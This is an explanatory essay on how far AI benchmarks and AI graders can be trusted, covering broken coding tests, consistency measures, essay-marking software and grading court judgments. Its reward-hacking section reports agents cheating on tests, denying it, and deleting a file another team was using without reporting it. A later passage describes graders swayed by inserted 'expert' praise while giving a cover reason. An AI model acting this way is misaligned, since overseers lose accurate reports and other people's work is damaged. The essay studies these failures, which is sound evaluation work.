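| Overly strict tests | The tests require one exact wording for the error message | A correct function fails |
| Underspecified prompt | Hidden tests also expect the function to reject decimals | A correct function fails |
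| Low-coverage tests | The tests try only the number −1 | A function that misses −2 passes |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt says to return zero, but the tests expect an error | A function that follows the prompt fails |

Many of these faults arise because benchmarks reuse tests written for another purpose. A programmer who fixes a bug writes tests to confirm that particular fix, so a different but correct fix can fail them. The original programmer may also have discussed the problem with a maintainer for weeks, while the AI agent receives only the written report.

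The two kinds of reviewer differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. Both figures may be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the first filter had marked as sound. That filter was based partly on failed attempts, so it could easily miss a task that every model passes for a bad reason.

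If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score only 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks that made up at least another 10% of the benchmark, or a third of all the broken ones. The score doesn't show how it passed them. In some cases it may have written an incomplete fix that the tests weren't thorough enough to catch. In others it may have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, or remembered the original fix from its training data.

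A benchmark's average score can be right even when many of the individual grades are wrong, because tests that fail good work can offset tests that pass bad work. Suppose 50 of 100 patches are good. If tests that are too strict fail ten of the good patches and tests that check too little pass ten of the bad ones, the score is 50%, which is correct. But a fifth of the patches that passed are bad, so someone who merges everything that passes will add ten bad patches to the project.

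Software is still an easier case than most, because nearly everyone agrees that a bug fix should fix the bug. Many of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed had missing or contested definitions, and the review's figures imply that only about 41% gave a widely accepted definition of what a pass was supposed to show. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is roughly what the maintainers' study did for SWE-bench Verified.

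Contamination is also a risk well beyond software. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused questions from earlier benchmarks or human exams. A model may have been trained on those questions and on discussions of their answers.

Most of the articles also lacked statistical tests, which matter when scores are close. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If another model scores 74% and the two make unrelated mistakes, the standard error of the difference is more than 6 points, so the four-point lead could easily be luck. Reports of new models often emphasize leads this small.

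### Right once or right every time

A benchmark score usually comes from one attempt at each question. A score of 97% suggests that a model can do nearly all of the tasks, but showing that a user can rely on it to do them requires a different measurement.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or object arrangements. Each model answered every question six times.

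Suppose a model answers a question correctly on five of its six attempts. Its single-try score is 5/6, or 83%. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four attempts, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. There are 15 ways to choose four attempts from six, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong answer, so the chance is a third. To score a family, they multiply the chances for its four questions. The family score is the chance that all 16 drawn attempts are correct, so a high score requires consistency on all four questions.

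| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single try but 29 points apart when they have to be right on every try.

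Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 attempts counts as a failure. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than this because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right with one try and 97.9% with four, so when it failed a question, it nearly always failed it again.

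Users would struggle to anticipate such failures and work around them, because a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on others in the same family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11. A benchmark that included one of those three instead would have suggested that almost every model had the skill.

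Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in their trial group got it wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and on text-only families, the best nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Four people tried the first question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right, but all four were right on 86 of the 136 questions (63%). The comparison with models is inexact, because this test used four different people rather than one model trying four times. Still, the results suggest that people's unreliability wouldn't show in a single score either.

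An AI grader compared each answer with a reference answer. A second AI model checked the answers the grader had marked wrong and found that only about 3% might have been right. This check didn't cover the answers marked right, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

### Passing without doing the task

An AI agent can also pass by cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. An agent that passes by searching for the answer key hasn't attempted the work, whereas an incomplete patch that passes weak tests may be an honest mistake.

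Some of the clearest figures come from cybersecurity tests, many of which require an agent to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The grader checks only whether the flag is right. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks with three different sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Agents searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the test's own files.

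The average pass rate was 41.5%, but agents solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Anyone who read only the pass rates would have overestimated the models' hacking ability, and quite possibly been wrong about which model was best.

Telling the agents not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more often after receiving them. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that all five leading models it tested cheated in cybersecurity tests, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

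The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking benchmark covering 20 models and 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. It was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

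Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done. A grader that measured only free space would have given the agent full marks.

These rates are a reason to trust a pass from one model more than the same pass from another. But they can't simply be subtracted from a model's score on another benchmark, because how much an agent cheats depends on what the task makes possible. A model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios might cheat more where the answers are easy to find.

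Cheating is also hard to count. People or AI graders usually have to review records of what the agent did, and Efroni notes that both can be unreliable. One remedy is to plant a known shortcut in each task so that a program can detect when an agent takes it. This gives a reliable count of planted shortcuts, but an agent might still find others.

Accepting any work that passes may encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else do it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The rate fell to 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt.

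## If an AI grader agrees with people, can its marks be trusted?

An AI reviewer can discourage cheating only if it can tell cheating from honest work. Developers usually defend an AI grader by showing that its marks agree with people's. Essay markers have argued over this kind of evidence since the 1960s, when computers could do little more than count an essay's words and commas.

### Counting commas

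Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. A computer of the time couldn't judge whether a pupil had chosen words well, but it could count the words that weren't on a list of common ones. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page (1967) called the quality a reader cares about a "trin", from "intrinsic", and what the computer counts instead a "prox", from "approximation". Today these are called a construct and a proxy.

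At least four teachers marked each of 272 essays by American high-school pupils. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each one. Page then used multiple regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that brought the weighted sum of the proxes as close as possible to the teachers' marks.

Teachers gave higher marks to essays with longer words (a correlation of 0.51), more commas (0.34) and more words overall (0.32), and lower marks to essays that relied on common words (−0.48). The weighted sum of all 30 proxes had a correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' marks. Page also used weights from half of the essays to mark the other half. He printed the correlations between each pair of markers (four teachers and the computer) under the heading "Which One is the Computer?", and they ranged from 0.44 to 0.61.

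The program largely ignored word order, so shuffling the words within each sentence would probably have changed an essay's mark very little. Critics also expected it to fail on creativity. Page had teachers rate another 256 essays on five traits, and the same 30 proxes predicted the creativity ratings about as well as the ratings for mechanics such as spelling (0.71 and 0.69). Pupils who write creatively also tend to write at length and know more words, and the proxes can reflect this even though commas and long words don't measure creativity.

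Page was still defending the approach decades later, telling Education Week (1995) that "the proxes do a good job". That was a fair claim for essays by pupils who didn't know what the computer was counting.

### Top marks for nonsense

Essay-marking software was already an industry by 2012, when Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared programs from nine developers. Education Week (2012) described their sample as 22,000 essays from six US states. Each program learned from essays that people had marked, then predicted the marks people would give other essays. The study became well known for its claim that the programs were as accurate as human readers.

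Les Perelman of MIT disputes that the data support this. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), he objects that the study never defined good writing, the quality it was supposed to measure, and that half of the samples were one-paragraph answers rather than essays. The shortest of the eight sets of answers averaged 94 words, according to a review published by the Ohio Legislature (2018).

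In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates attacked the programs more directly by building the BABEL Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces pages of grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes submitting 38 of these essays to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for postgraduate admission. The site used e-rater, a marking program from the testing company ETS. Sixteen essays received a 6, the highest mark, including one that contained the words "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, because Perelman had shuffled together the paragraphs of two shorter essays to exploit e-rater's tendency to give longer essays higher marks.

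Three ETS-affiliated researchers, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), replied with *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They built a filter that distinguished BABEL essays from honest ones with 100% accuracy. When they ran it on 434,656 real exam answers, it flagged only 76, and human markers had already given all of those the lowest mark or no mark. The researchers also cite an experiment in which ETS replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same mark.

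This shows that ETS can catch a known trick without harming honest candidates. Perelman replies that nobody could use the generator in an exam hall, but that candidates can learn to pad their essays and memorise impressive words, and can change far more than 5% of them. The filter wouldn't catch that, and Cahill and colleagues concede that BABEL is only one way to game the program.

Some evidence suggests that real candidates benefited from e-rater's blind spots. Perelman cites ETS's own finding that e-rater marked candidates from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did on one of the exam's essays. The ETS researchers suggested that this might be because coaching schools had students memorise long passages. A person would notice that such a passage was slightly off topic, while e-rater would reward its good grammar and structure.

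### How an AI grader differs from e-rater

A modern AI grader is a language model, not a program that adds up features someone chose. Its builders prompt it to answer in a fixed form, such as "A", "B" or "tie", so that a program can read the verdict. They usually turn off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so that the same prompt gives the same verdict nearly every time.

To validate the grader, the builder calculates how often it agrees with people on a sample of replies. This check matters more for a language model than it did for e-rater. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, explains that experts can trace a mark from a program like e-rater back to the features that produced it. Nobody can yet do this satisfactorily for a language model. Asking the model to explain its mark doesn't solve the problem, because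 it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the mark. Agreement with people is therefore the main, and often the only, evidence that the marks mean anything.

### What 86% agreement can hide

Say that a solicitor and an AI grader each mark 100 letters as fit or unfit to send, and each passes 90:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solicitor passes | 83 | 7 |
| Solicitor fails | 7 | 3 |

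They agree on 86 letters, but a grader that passed 90% of letters at random, without reading them, would agree with the solicitor on 82%. Both would pass a letter 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

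Here that is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. As the table shows, the figure is low because the grader caught only three of the ten letters the solicitor failed, so a firm that relied on the grader would send out the other seven.

If the solicitor and the grader had each passed half of the letters, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. We can therefore learn little from a raw agreement rate unless we also know how common each verdict was.

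### Twenty-one graders on three test sets

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent test of AI graders. It covers 21 models from nine companies, which gave about 541,000 verdicts on three sets of paired replies. In one set, MT-Bench, human experts had said which of two chatbot replies they preferred, or called it a tie. In another, JudgeBench, one reply is objectively correct and the other isn't. The last column below shows how often a grader changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two replies.

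| Grader | Kappa, human preference (MT-Bench) | Kappa, correctness (JudgeBench) | Verdicts changed by swapping the order (JudgeBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 37% |

The best graders are very good at picking the correct reply, and they have improved quickly. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a kappa of only 0.31 on JudgeBench. But its kappa on human preference was 0.45, almost the same as GPT-5.4's nearly two years later. This may be because people disagree about which chatbot reply they like, which limits how well any grader can match them.

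A grader's rank on one test set is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A developer who chose it because it agreed well with human preferences, then used it to check whether answers were correct, would have picked one of the worst graders for the job.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people was between 79% and 85%, far above the kappas. Chance agreement explains only a small part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of a third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. Ties are a likelier explanation, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If so, the graders are good at picking the winner when people see one, but poor at recognising ties.

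The test may also understate what these models can do, because the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning for the models that have it built in. The newest of these models date from March 2026.

### Good at big differences, poor at small ones

Developers often use AI graders to decide whether a small change has improved a model. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) checked whether graders are precise enough for this.

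The benchmark AlpacaEval gives a model 805 prompts and has an AI grader compare each reply with one from a fixed reference model. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. Researchers check these scores by comparing the resulting ranking of models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two unnamed models.

Xu and colleagues measured how well the two rankings matched using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the length of replies, tau was 0.87, which means about 93% of pairs were in the same order. But among pairs whose AlpacaEval scores were less than two points apart, tau was 0.20, or about 60% in the same order. Recent papers report improvements of roughly two points. Other popular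 benchmarks did little better at the score gaps that matter for them, with a tau of 0.21 for Arena-Hard and 0.35 for MT-Bench.

A bathroom scale that is off by up to three kilos in either direction will still put most groups of people in the right order by weight, but it can't show whether a week of dieting took off half a kilo.

Some of the drop may come from the human votes, which may not show which of two nearly equal models is better either. The data also come from early-2024 models. Still, a correlation that mostly reflects much larger gaps between models can't justify a paper's claim of a two-point gain.

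### Order, length, style and the grader's own work

Averaging over many replies doesn't remove a grader's biases, so researchers test for them separately.

Some AI graders tend to choose whichever reply comes first, or whichever comes second. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent grader that Norman and colleagues tested, with a repeatability of 0.992 out of 1, but swapping the two replies changed 19% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined high repeatability with strong position bias. A builder who only repeated the test in the same order would have thought both graders were excellent. People show little position bias. In a database of more than 37 million comparisons of pupils' work kept by No More Marking, a British assessment company, they chose the piece on the left 51% of the time. The best AI graders now come close to that, and running every pair in both orders reveals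 the bias in the others.

Studies from around 2023 found that AI graders strongly favoured long replies. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this in 2026. For all 21 graders they tested, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They warn that they used only one prompt, and the bias seems to persist in other settings. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* found that AI systems marking students' work were oversensitive to length and range of vocabulary. Both findings may be right, because marking one long essay is a different task from choosing between two chatbot replies.

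The University of Cambridge researchers also found that the systems gave higher marks to essays with complex sentences and words that link ideas. Essay length and linking words were among Page's 30 proxes. A language model can apparently learn to reward such features from its training, without anyone programming it to count them.

A detailed rubric doesn't necessarily stop style from affecting the marks for other criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked four AI graders to score replies separately on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The scores for most pairs of criteria rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.93. That is suspicious, because a more complete reply is usually less concise. The separate scores didn't reliably account for the overall verdicts either. They left 26% of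 the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and around 90% for one version of DeepSeek-R1-32B. The AI graders may be adjusting their separate scores to fit an overall impression, as Sadler's human markers did. All four graders are old by now, and the study used a single benchmark.

An AI grader may favour text written by itself or by a similar model. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's replies may really be better, so a fair test has to compare the grader's marks with people's marks on the same texts. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found this bias, but they didn't test their own 21 graders for it. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) offers indirect evidence, because all the models tested agreed with people more about human writing than about machine writing. A bias towards machine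 text would explain this, but machine text might also be harder to grade. Until there are good figures for current models, it seems sensible not to let a model grade its own output.

### Where AI graders match people

The same study by Bavaresco and colleagues also contains some of the best evidence in favour of AI graders. Its collection, JUDGE-BENCH (not the JudgeBench that Norman and colleagues used), combines 20 sets of texts that people had already rated for qualities such as grammar, fluency and factual accuracy. The researchers gave 11 models the same instructions the people had received, where these were available. They also estimated how well a typical individual agreed with the combined opinion of all the human raters, which is a fair target for a machine.

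On some tasks, GPT-4o agreed with the combined human ratings about as well as a typical person did, or better. Its recipe ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the combined ratings, compared with 0.65 for a typical individual. When it checked whether summaries were faithful to their sources, its kappa was 0.72, compared with 0.74 for an individual. It also did well at judging steps in mathematical reasoning and deciding which reply had followed an instruction.

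GPT-4o did badly on other tasks. On one set of ratings of how safe a conversation was, its kappa was −0.24, worse than chance, partly because models often refused to rate sensitive topics. None of the models was good at predicting which conversations people would find engaging. Averaged over the tasks that asked for a category, such as "safe" or "unsafe", GPT-4o's kappa was 0.28. These models date from 2024, and today's would surely score higher on many of the tasks. But the same model could grade as well as a person on one task and be useless on another, and how hard people found the tasks didn't fully explain the difference.

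Every model also agreed more with non-experts than with experts when it gave marks on a scale. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely more on surface features, which language models are good at picking up, while experts apply stricter standards from their field. If they are right, this is a particular concern for legal work, where the expert's standard is the one that counts.

The research organisation RAND looked for the best way to set up a grader that gives each answer a mark. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods on four sets of expert-marked work, which included persuasive essays and long answers about biology:

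- giving the model the whole rubric in one prompt
- having a model rewrite the rubric first
- having the grader go through a list of separate items
- breaking the criteria down into smaller and smaller ones
- using software to search for the wording of the prompt that works best

The plain rubric did best, cutting the average error against the experts' marks by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. On a ten-point scale, that would be about 1 to 2.5 marks. Breaking the criteria down did consistently worse, as Sadler's point about interacting criteria would suggest. Rewriting the rubric and searching for better prompts often made the grader fit its practice examples instead of the real task.

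In several cases, the plain rubric also matched or beat non-expert human markers, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human group was a small pilot, so this is only weak evidence about people in general. But an AI grader looks like a good choice for the many benchmarks that would otherwise use non-expert markers or none. Dev and colleagues advise checking the grader against experts in the field before using it.

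### Two hundred thousand pieces of children's writing

Some of the largest trials have taken place in British schools. No More Marking ranks pupils' writing by comparative judgment. Teachers choose the better of two pieces, and a statistical model turns thousands of these choices into a scale from about 300 to 700. Language models made baffling errors when the company first asked them to mark pieces one at a time, but they did much better when asked to compare pairs.

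No More Marking's *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?* describes a trial with 3,851 pupils aged 10 and 11, in which the AI agreed with 82% of 3,825 comparisons made by teachers. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports 83% agreement with 133,983 teacher decisions in a later assessment of about 70,000 pieces by older pupils. The company says that teachers agree with one another at about the same rate. Chance agreement is about 50% when there are only two options, so 83% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66, much higher than the same percentage would give for our solicitor.

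No More Marking itself points out that 82% agreement is easier to reach than people think, because many pairs contain one clearly better piece that any sensible marker would pick. It therefore also reports how far apart the two pieces were on the scale when the teacher and the AI disagreed. In the larger assessment, half of the disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart, and only 324 decisions, or 0.24% of the total, involved a gap of more than 80. No More Marking reviewed the biggest disagreements and concluded that the teacher had been wrong in all of them. In the example it shows, untidy handwriting had hidden a good piece of writing.

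These results are impressive, and the size of the disagreements is more informative than a raw agreement rate. But the company that decided who had been wrong also sells the service. The AI also made most of the decisions behind the scale (92% in the trial with younger pupils), so a small gap between two pieces partly reflects the AI's own judgement that they were close. Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal mistakes that teachers and the AI both make.

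The AI agreed with teachers 77% of the time on history, compared with the 85% that No More Marking typically gets for writing, according to the Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool*. In history, pupils also have to get the facts and the argument right. This is a single trial, but it fits the suspicion that AI graders are better at assessing the quality of prose than the quality of its content.

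### What an ordinary sample leaves out

Williamson passes on a warning from ETS's guidelines that equal rates of disagreement may not mean equal reliability. Two teachers might disagree about 18% of pairs, and so might a teacher and an AI, but the causes may differ. People disagree with each other mostly because of individual quirks, which vary from marker to marker. When a person disagrees with a machine, part of the cause may be a systematic difference, which the machine will repeat on every piece it marks.

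Using several AI graders may not remove such a difference. The University of Cambridge researchers found that AI systems agreed with one another more than with human markers, and their agreement with one another was often excellent. Someone who had only the AI marks would have taken this agreement as a sign that the marks were right.

Williamson also reports a more basic point from research on essay marking, that people and machines can agree closely while basing their marks on different things. Page's computer used commas and the teachers used ideas, and their marks agreed because pupils who had one usually had the other. Agreement on ordinary essays therefore doesn't show whether the computer can correctly mark an essay that has the commas but lacks the ideas.

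Nonsense essays like BABEL's are too rare for a random sample to reveal that a grader scores them wrongly. ETS's filter flagged 76 of 434,656 real answers, or about one in 5,700, as resembling BABEL's nonsense. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 answers would have an 84% chance of containing none. A grader that gave nonsense full marks could therefore pass the usual validation with a perfect kappa.

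The University of Cambridge project found that AI marks bunched towards the middle and were least accurate for the strongest and weakest students. A grader like that can do reasonably well on a typical class, because most students are in the middle. It is less reliable for picking out the best essay, because that depends on its marks for the strongest students.

Text in an output can also sway the grader. In an early trial with a model from October 2024, No More Marking added two made-up experts to the prompt, who both said the weaker of two children's stories was better. The AI changed 75% of its decisions. A pupil could do the same within a story. When the company ended the weaker story with a line of praise from "experts" and the stronger one with a line of criticism from them, the AI switched to the weaker story. It justified the choice with a sensible-sounding paragraph about spelling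 and structure that didn't mention the experts.

Newer models may be much harder to fool in this way. The 82% and 83% agreement rates don't show whether this is so, because the reports don't describe any pupils who tried to fool the grader. Williamson notes that students are very likely to change how they write once they know a machine will mark their work. A language model trained against a grader can adapt in the same way, with far more attempts than any student gets.

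We can only learn how a grader treats strange work by giving it some, such as nonsense in long words, a story that includes praise of itself, or a brilliant essay in short, plain sentences. Perelman needed only 38 essays to find a fault in e-rater that thousands of ordinary essays would probably not have revealed.

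## Can an AI grader tell a good court judgment from a poor one?

A court judgment is a court's written decision with its reasons. Judgments are harder for an AI to grade than school essays, because a judgment can be clear, well organised and correct about the law, and still be wrong about what happened. The question is also becoming practical. At the D.C. Circuit Judicial Conference, a meeting attended by American federal judges, the most consistent question from the audience was whether courts should use AI, according to an account by speakers published in Lawfare.

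### What a court judgment has to do

Suppose the shopkeeper with the leaking roof goes to court. The lease requires the landlord to repair the roof within a month of hearing about a leak. The shopkeeper says the landlord's managing agent heard about it in March, and is claiming compensation for stock that rain ruined in May. The agent says nobody mentioned a leak until June.

The judge has to find the facts, which here means deciding when the agent knew by weighing the evidence of two people who contradict each other. The judge then applies the law to those facts and answers the losing side's arguments, so that the loser can see why they failed and consider an appeal. In common-law countries, a higher court's ruling also binds courts in later cases, so it has to make sense for landlords and tenants who weren't part of this one. The judge also takes responsibility for the decision as a named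 public official.

Some of this leaves more evidence in the text than the rest:

| What the judgment must do | What a grader can check in the text | What the text doesn't settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the facts | Whether the findings are clear and consistent | Whether they are true |
| Weigh the evidence | Whether it gives reasons for believing a witness | Whether it overlooked evidence on the other side |
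| Apply the law | Whether the cited rules exist and it covers their conditions | Whether it picked the right rule for an unusual case |
| Answer the losing side | Whether it responds to the arguments it reports | Whether it reports the loser's best argument |
| Bind later cases | Whether it states a usable rule | How the rule will work in cases nobody foresaw |
| Carry responsibility | Whether it has a judge's name on it | Whether that judge really considered the case |

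A grader can do better if it also receives the case file, because it can then compare the findings with the documents and look for arguments that the judgment left out. But the file won't show how the agent would have answered a question that nobody asked at the hearing. Reading also can't establish whether a judge has taken responsibility for the decision, because a clerk's draft could contain the same words.

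The law is the easiest part of a judgment to check. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention more than 120 documented instances of AI making up legal citations or law, and a program can look up whether a cited case exists. It is harder to notice when a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for. Easy checks can also make a product look better than it is. Paxton AI advertised more than 94% accuracy at classifying how one case treats another. According to the paper, it had tested whether a case explicitly overruled another, a task on which even simple word-counting models are nearly perfect. Guha and colleagues think automated measurement in law always needs people to check its validity, partly because many legal tasks have no agreed standard of quality.

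### Does sounding like a judge amount to judging?

Some legal scholars object to assessing AI judges by the text they write at all. They argue that a document counts as a court judgment because of how its author reached the decision. A judge questions witnesses, draws on experience of how people behave, and follows the law because it is binding. A language model can produce the same paragraphs without doing any of this, so producing them is no evidence that it can judge.

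Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even if an AI system could accurately predict how a good judge would decide a case, its answer would not be a valid decision. A valid decision has to rest on the right kind of reasons, and the system's answer would come from correlations instead, for example between patterns of syntax in legal texts.

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) takes the opposite side in *Chief Justice Robots*, telling readers to "consider the output, not the method". He proposes a contest between a program and, say, ten average human performers, marked by a panel of experts who don't know which results are the machine's. If the program does at least as well as the average person, he considers it good enough for the job. The panel should judge legal opinions by how persuasive they are, because a panellist who is persuaded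 by an argument has concluded that its result is correct.

Volokh limits this criterion to questions of law and its application to the facts, and says that finding the facts needs a different test. The limit is important because a judgment that calls the agent "a careful and consistent witness" may persuade every reader who hasn't seen the paperwork. The test also depends on having human experts on the panel. If an AI grader replaced them, a win would show only that one AI system's writing persuades another.

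A more recent defence is based on predictability. Kieffaber (2025), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country where legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask the model whether something they plan to do is legal, and it will give the same answer if the state later prosecutes them. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to apply laws as written, should welcome this because predictability is their real aim.

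Predictability is a kind of reliability, so a system could be perfectly predictable and still wrong about the law every time. Kieffaber rules this out by asking readers to assume that Judge.AI works, which leaves open how its builders would find out whether it does. Judge.AI also decides cases from facts that someone submits to it, so it never has to choose between the shopkeeper and the agent.

Even where the facts are settled, people disagree about what makes a decision good. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o's decisions were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. The defendant's character had a marginal influence on the human judges, according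 to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

Whether GPT-4o did better depends on how much a reader thinks judges should allow for mercy. An AI grader with GPT-4o's tendencies might mark down a merciful judgment, yet its score would look like a neutral measure of quality.

### Marking drafts against what the court wrote

The closest thing to a benchmark for court judgments is *CaseGen* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), from China. It sets an AI system four tasks for each of 500 real cases: drafting the defence statement, writing up the facts, composing the court's legal reasoning and stating the result.

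At each stage, the system receives the real earlier documents instead of its own drafts, so that a mistake doesn't carry over into later stages. This makes the stages easier to score separately, but it also removes much of the judging the system would otherwise have to do. When it writes the reasoning, it already has the facts as the court found them, and when it writes the result, it also has the court's reasoning, which will often make it obvious who won.

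The fact-finding task has a less visible problem. The two sides' statements can conflict, but the evidence always agrees with the court. Published Chinese judgments usually name the evidence without reproducing it, so legal experts had to write out its contents. They worked backwards from the facts the court had found, left out anything uncertain or possibly false, and added evidence wherever a finding would otherwise have lacked support. In our case, they would have left out the agent's testimony if the court had disbelieved it, which would have removed the main difficulty.

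GPT-4o then graded each draft, using the text from the real case as a reference. It gave marks from 1 to 10 on criteria such as legal accuracy, logical coherence and completeness, then an overall mark. The prompt template suggests an 8 for the reference text and reserves 9 and 10 for drafts that are significantly better. It would be hard for a draft to earn a 9 or 10 by disagreeing with the court. One criterion for the reasoning task is whether the draft identifies the same issues in dispute as the reference. If the court misjudged a witness, a draft that assessed the witness correctly would probably lose marks.

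To check the grader, three legal experts marked 600 texts that three AI models had written for 50 of the cases. Li and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between the grader's marks and the experts'. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and ranges from −1, when one is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical.

The published average scores show that the 0.75 correlation measures agreement about how the three models rank, not about the 600 individual texts. For each task, the grader's and the experts' averages each rank the models. The two rankings match for defence statements and legal reasoning (a correlation of 1) and differ by one swap for facts and results (0.5 each). The mean of those four correlations is exactly 0.75, and the same method reproduces the two other correlations in the paper.

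The validation therefore rests on four rankings of three models. A grader that ordered the models at random for each task would score 0.75 or higher about 2.5% of the time, so the result is some evidence that this grader can identify which model is better on average. A court would want to know which of two judgments in the same case is better, and the result provides no evidence that the grader can identify that.

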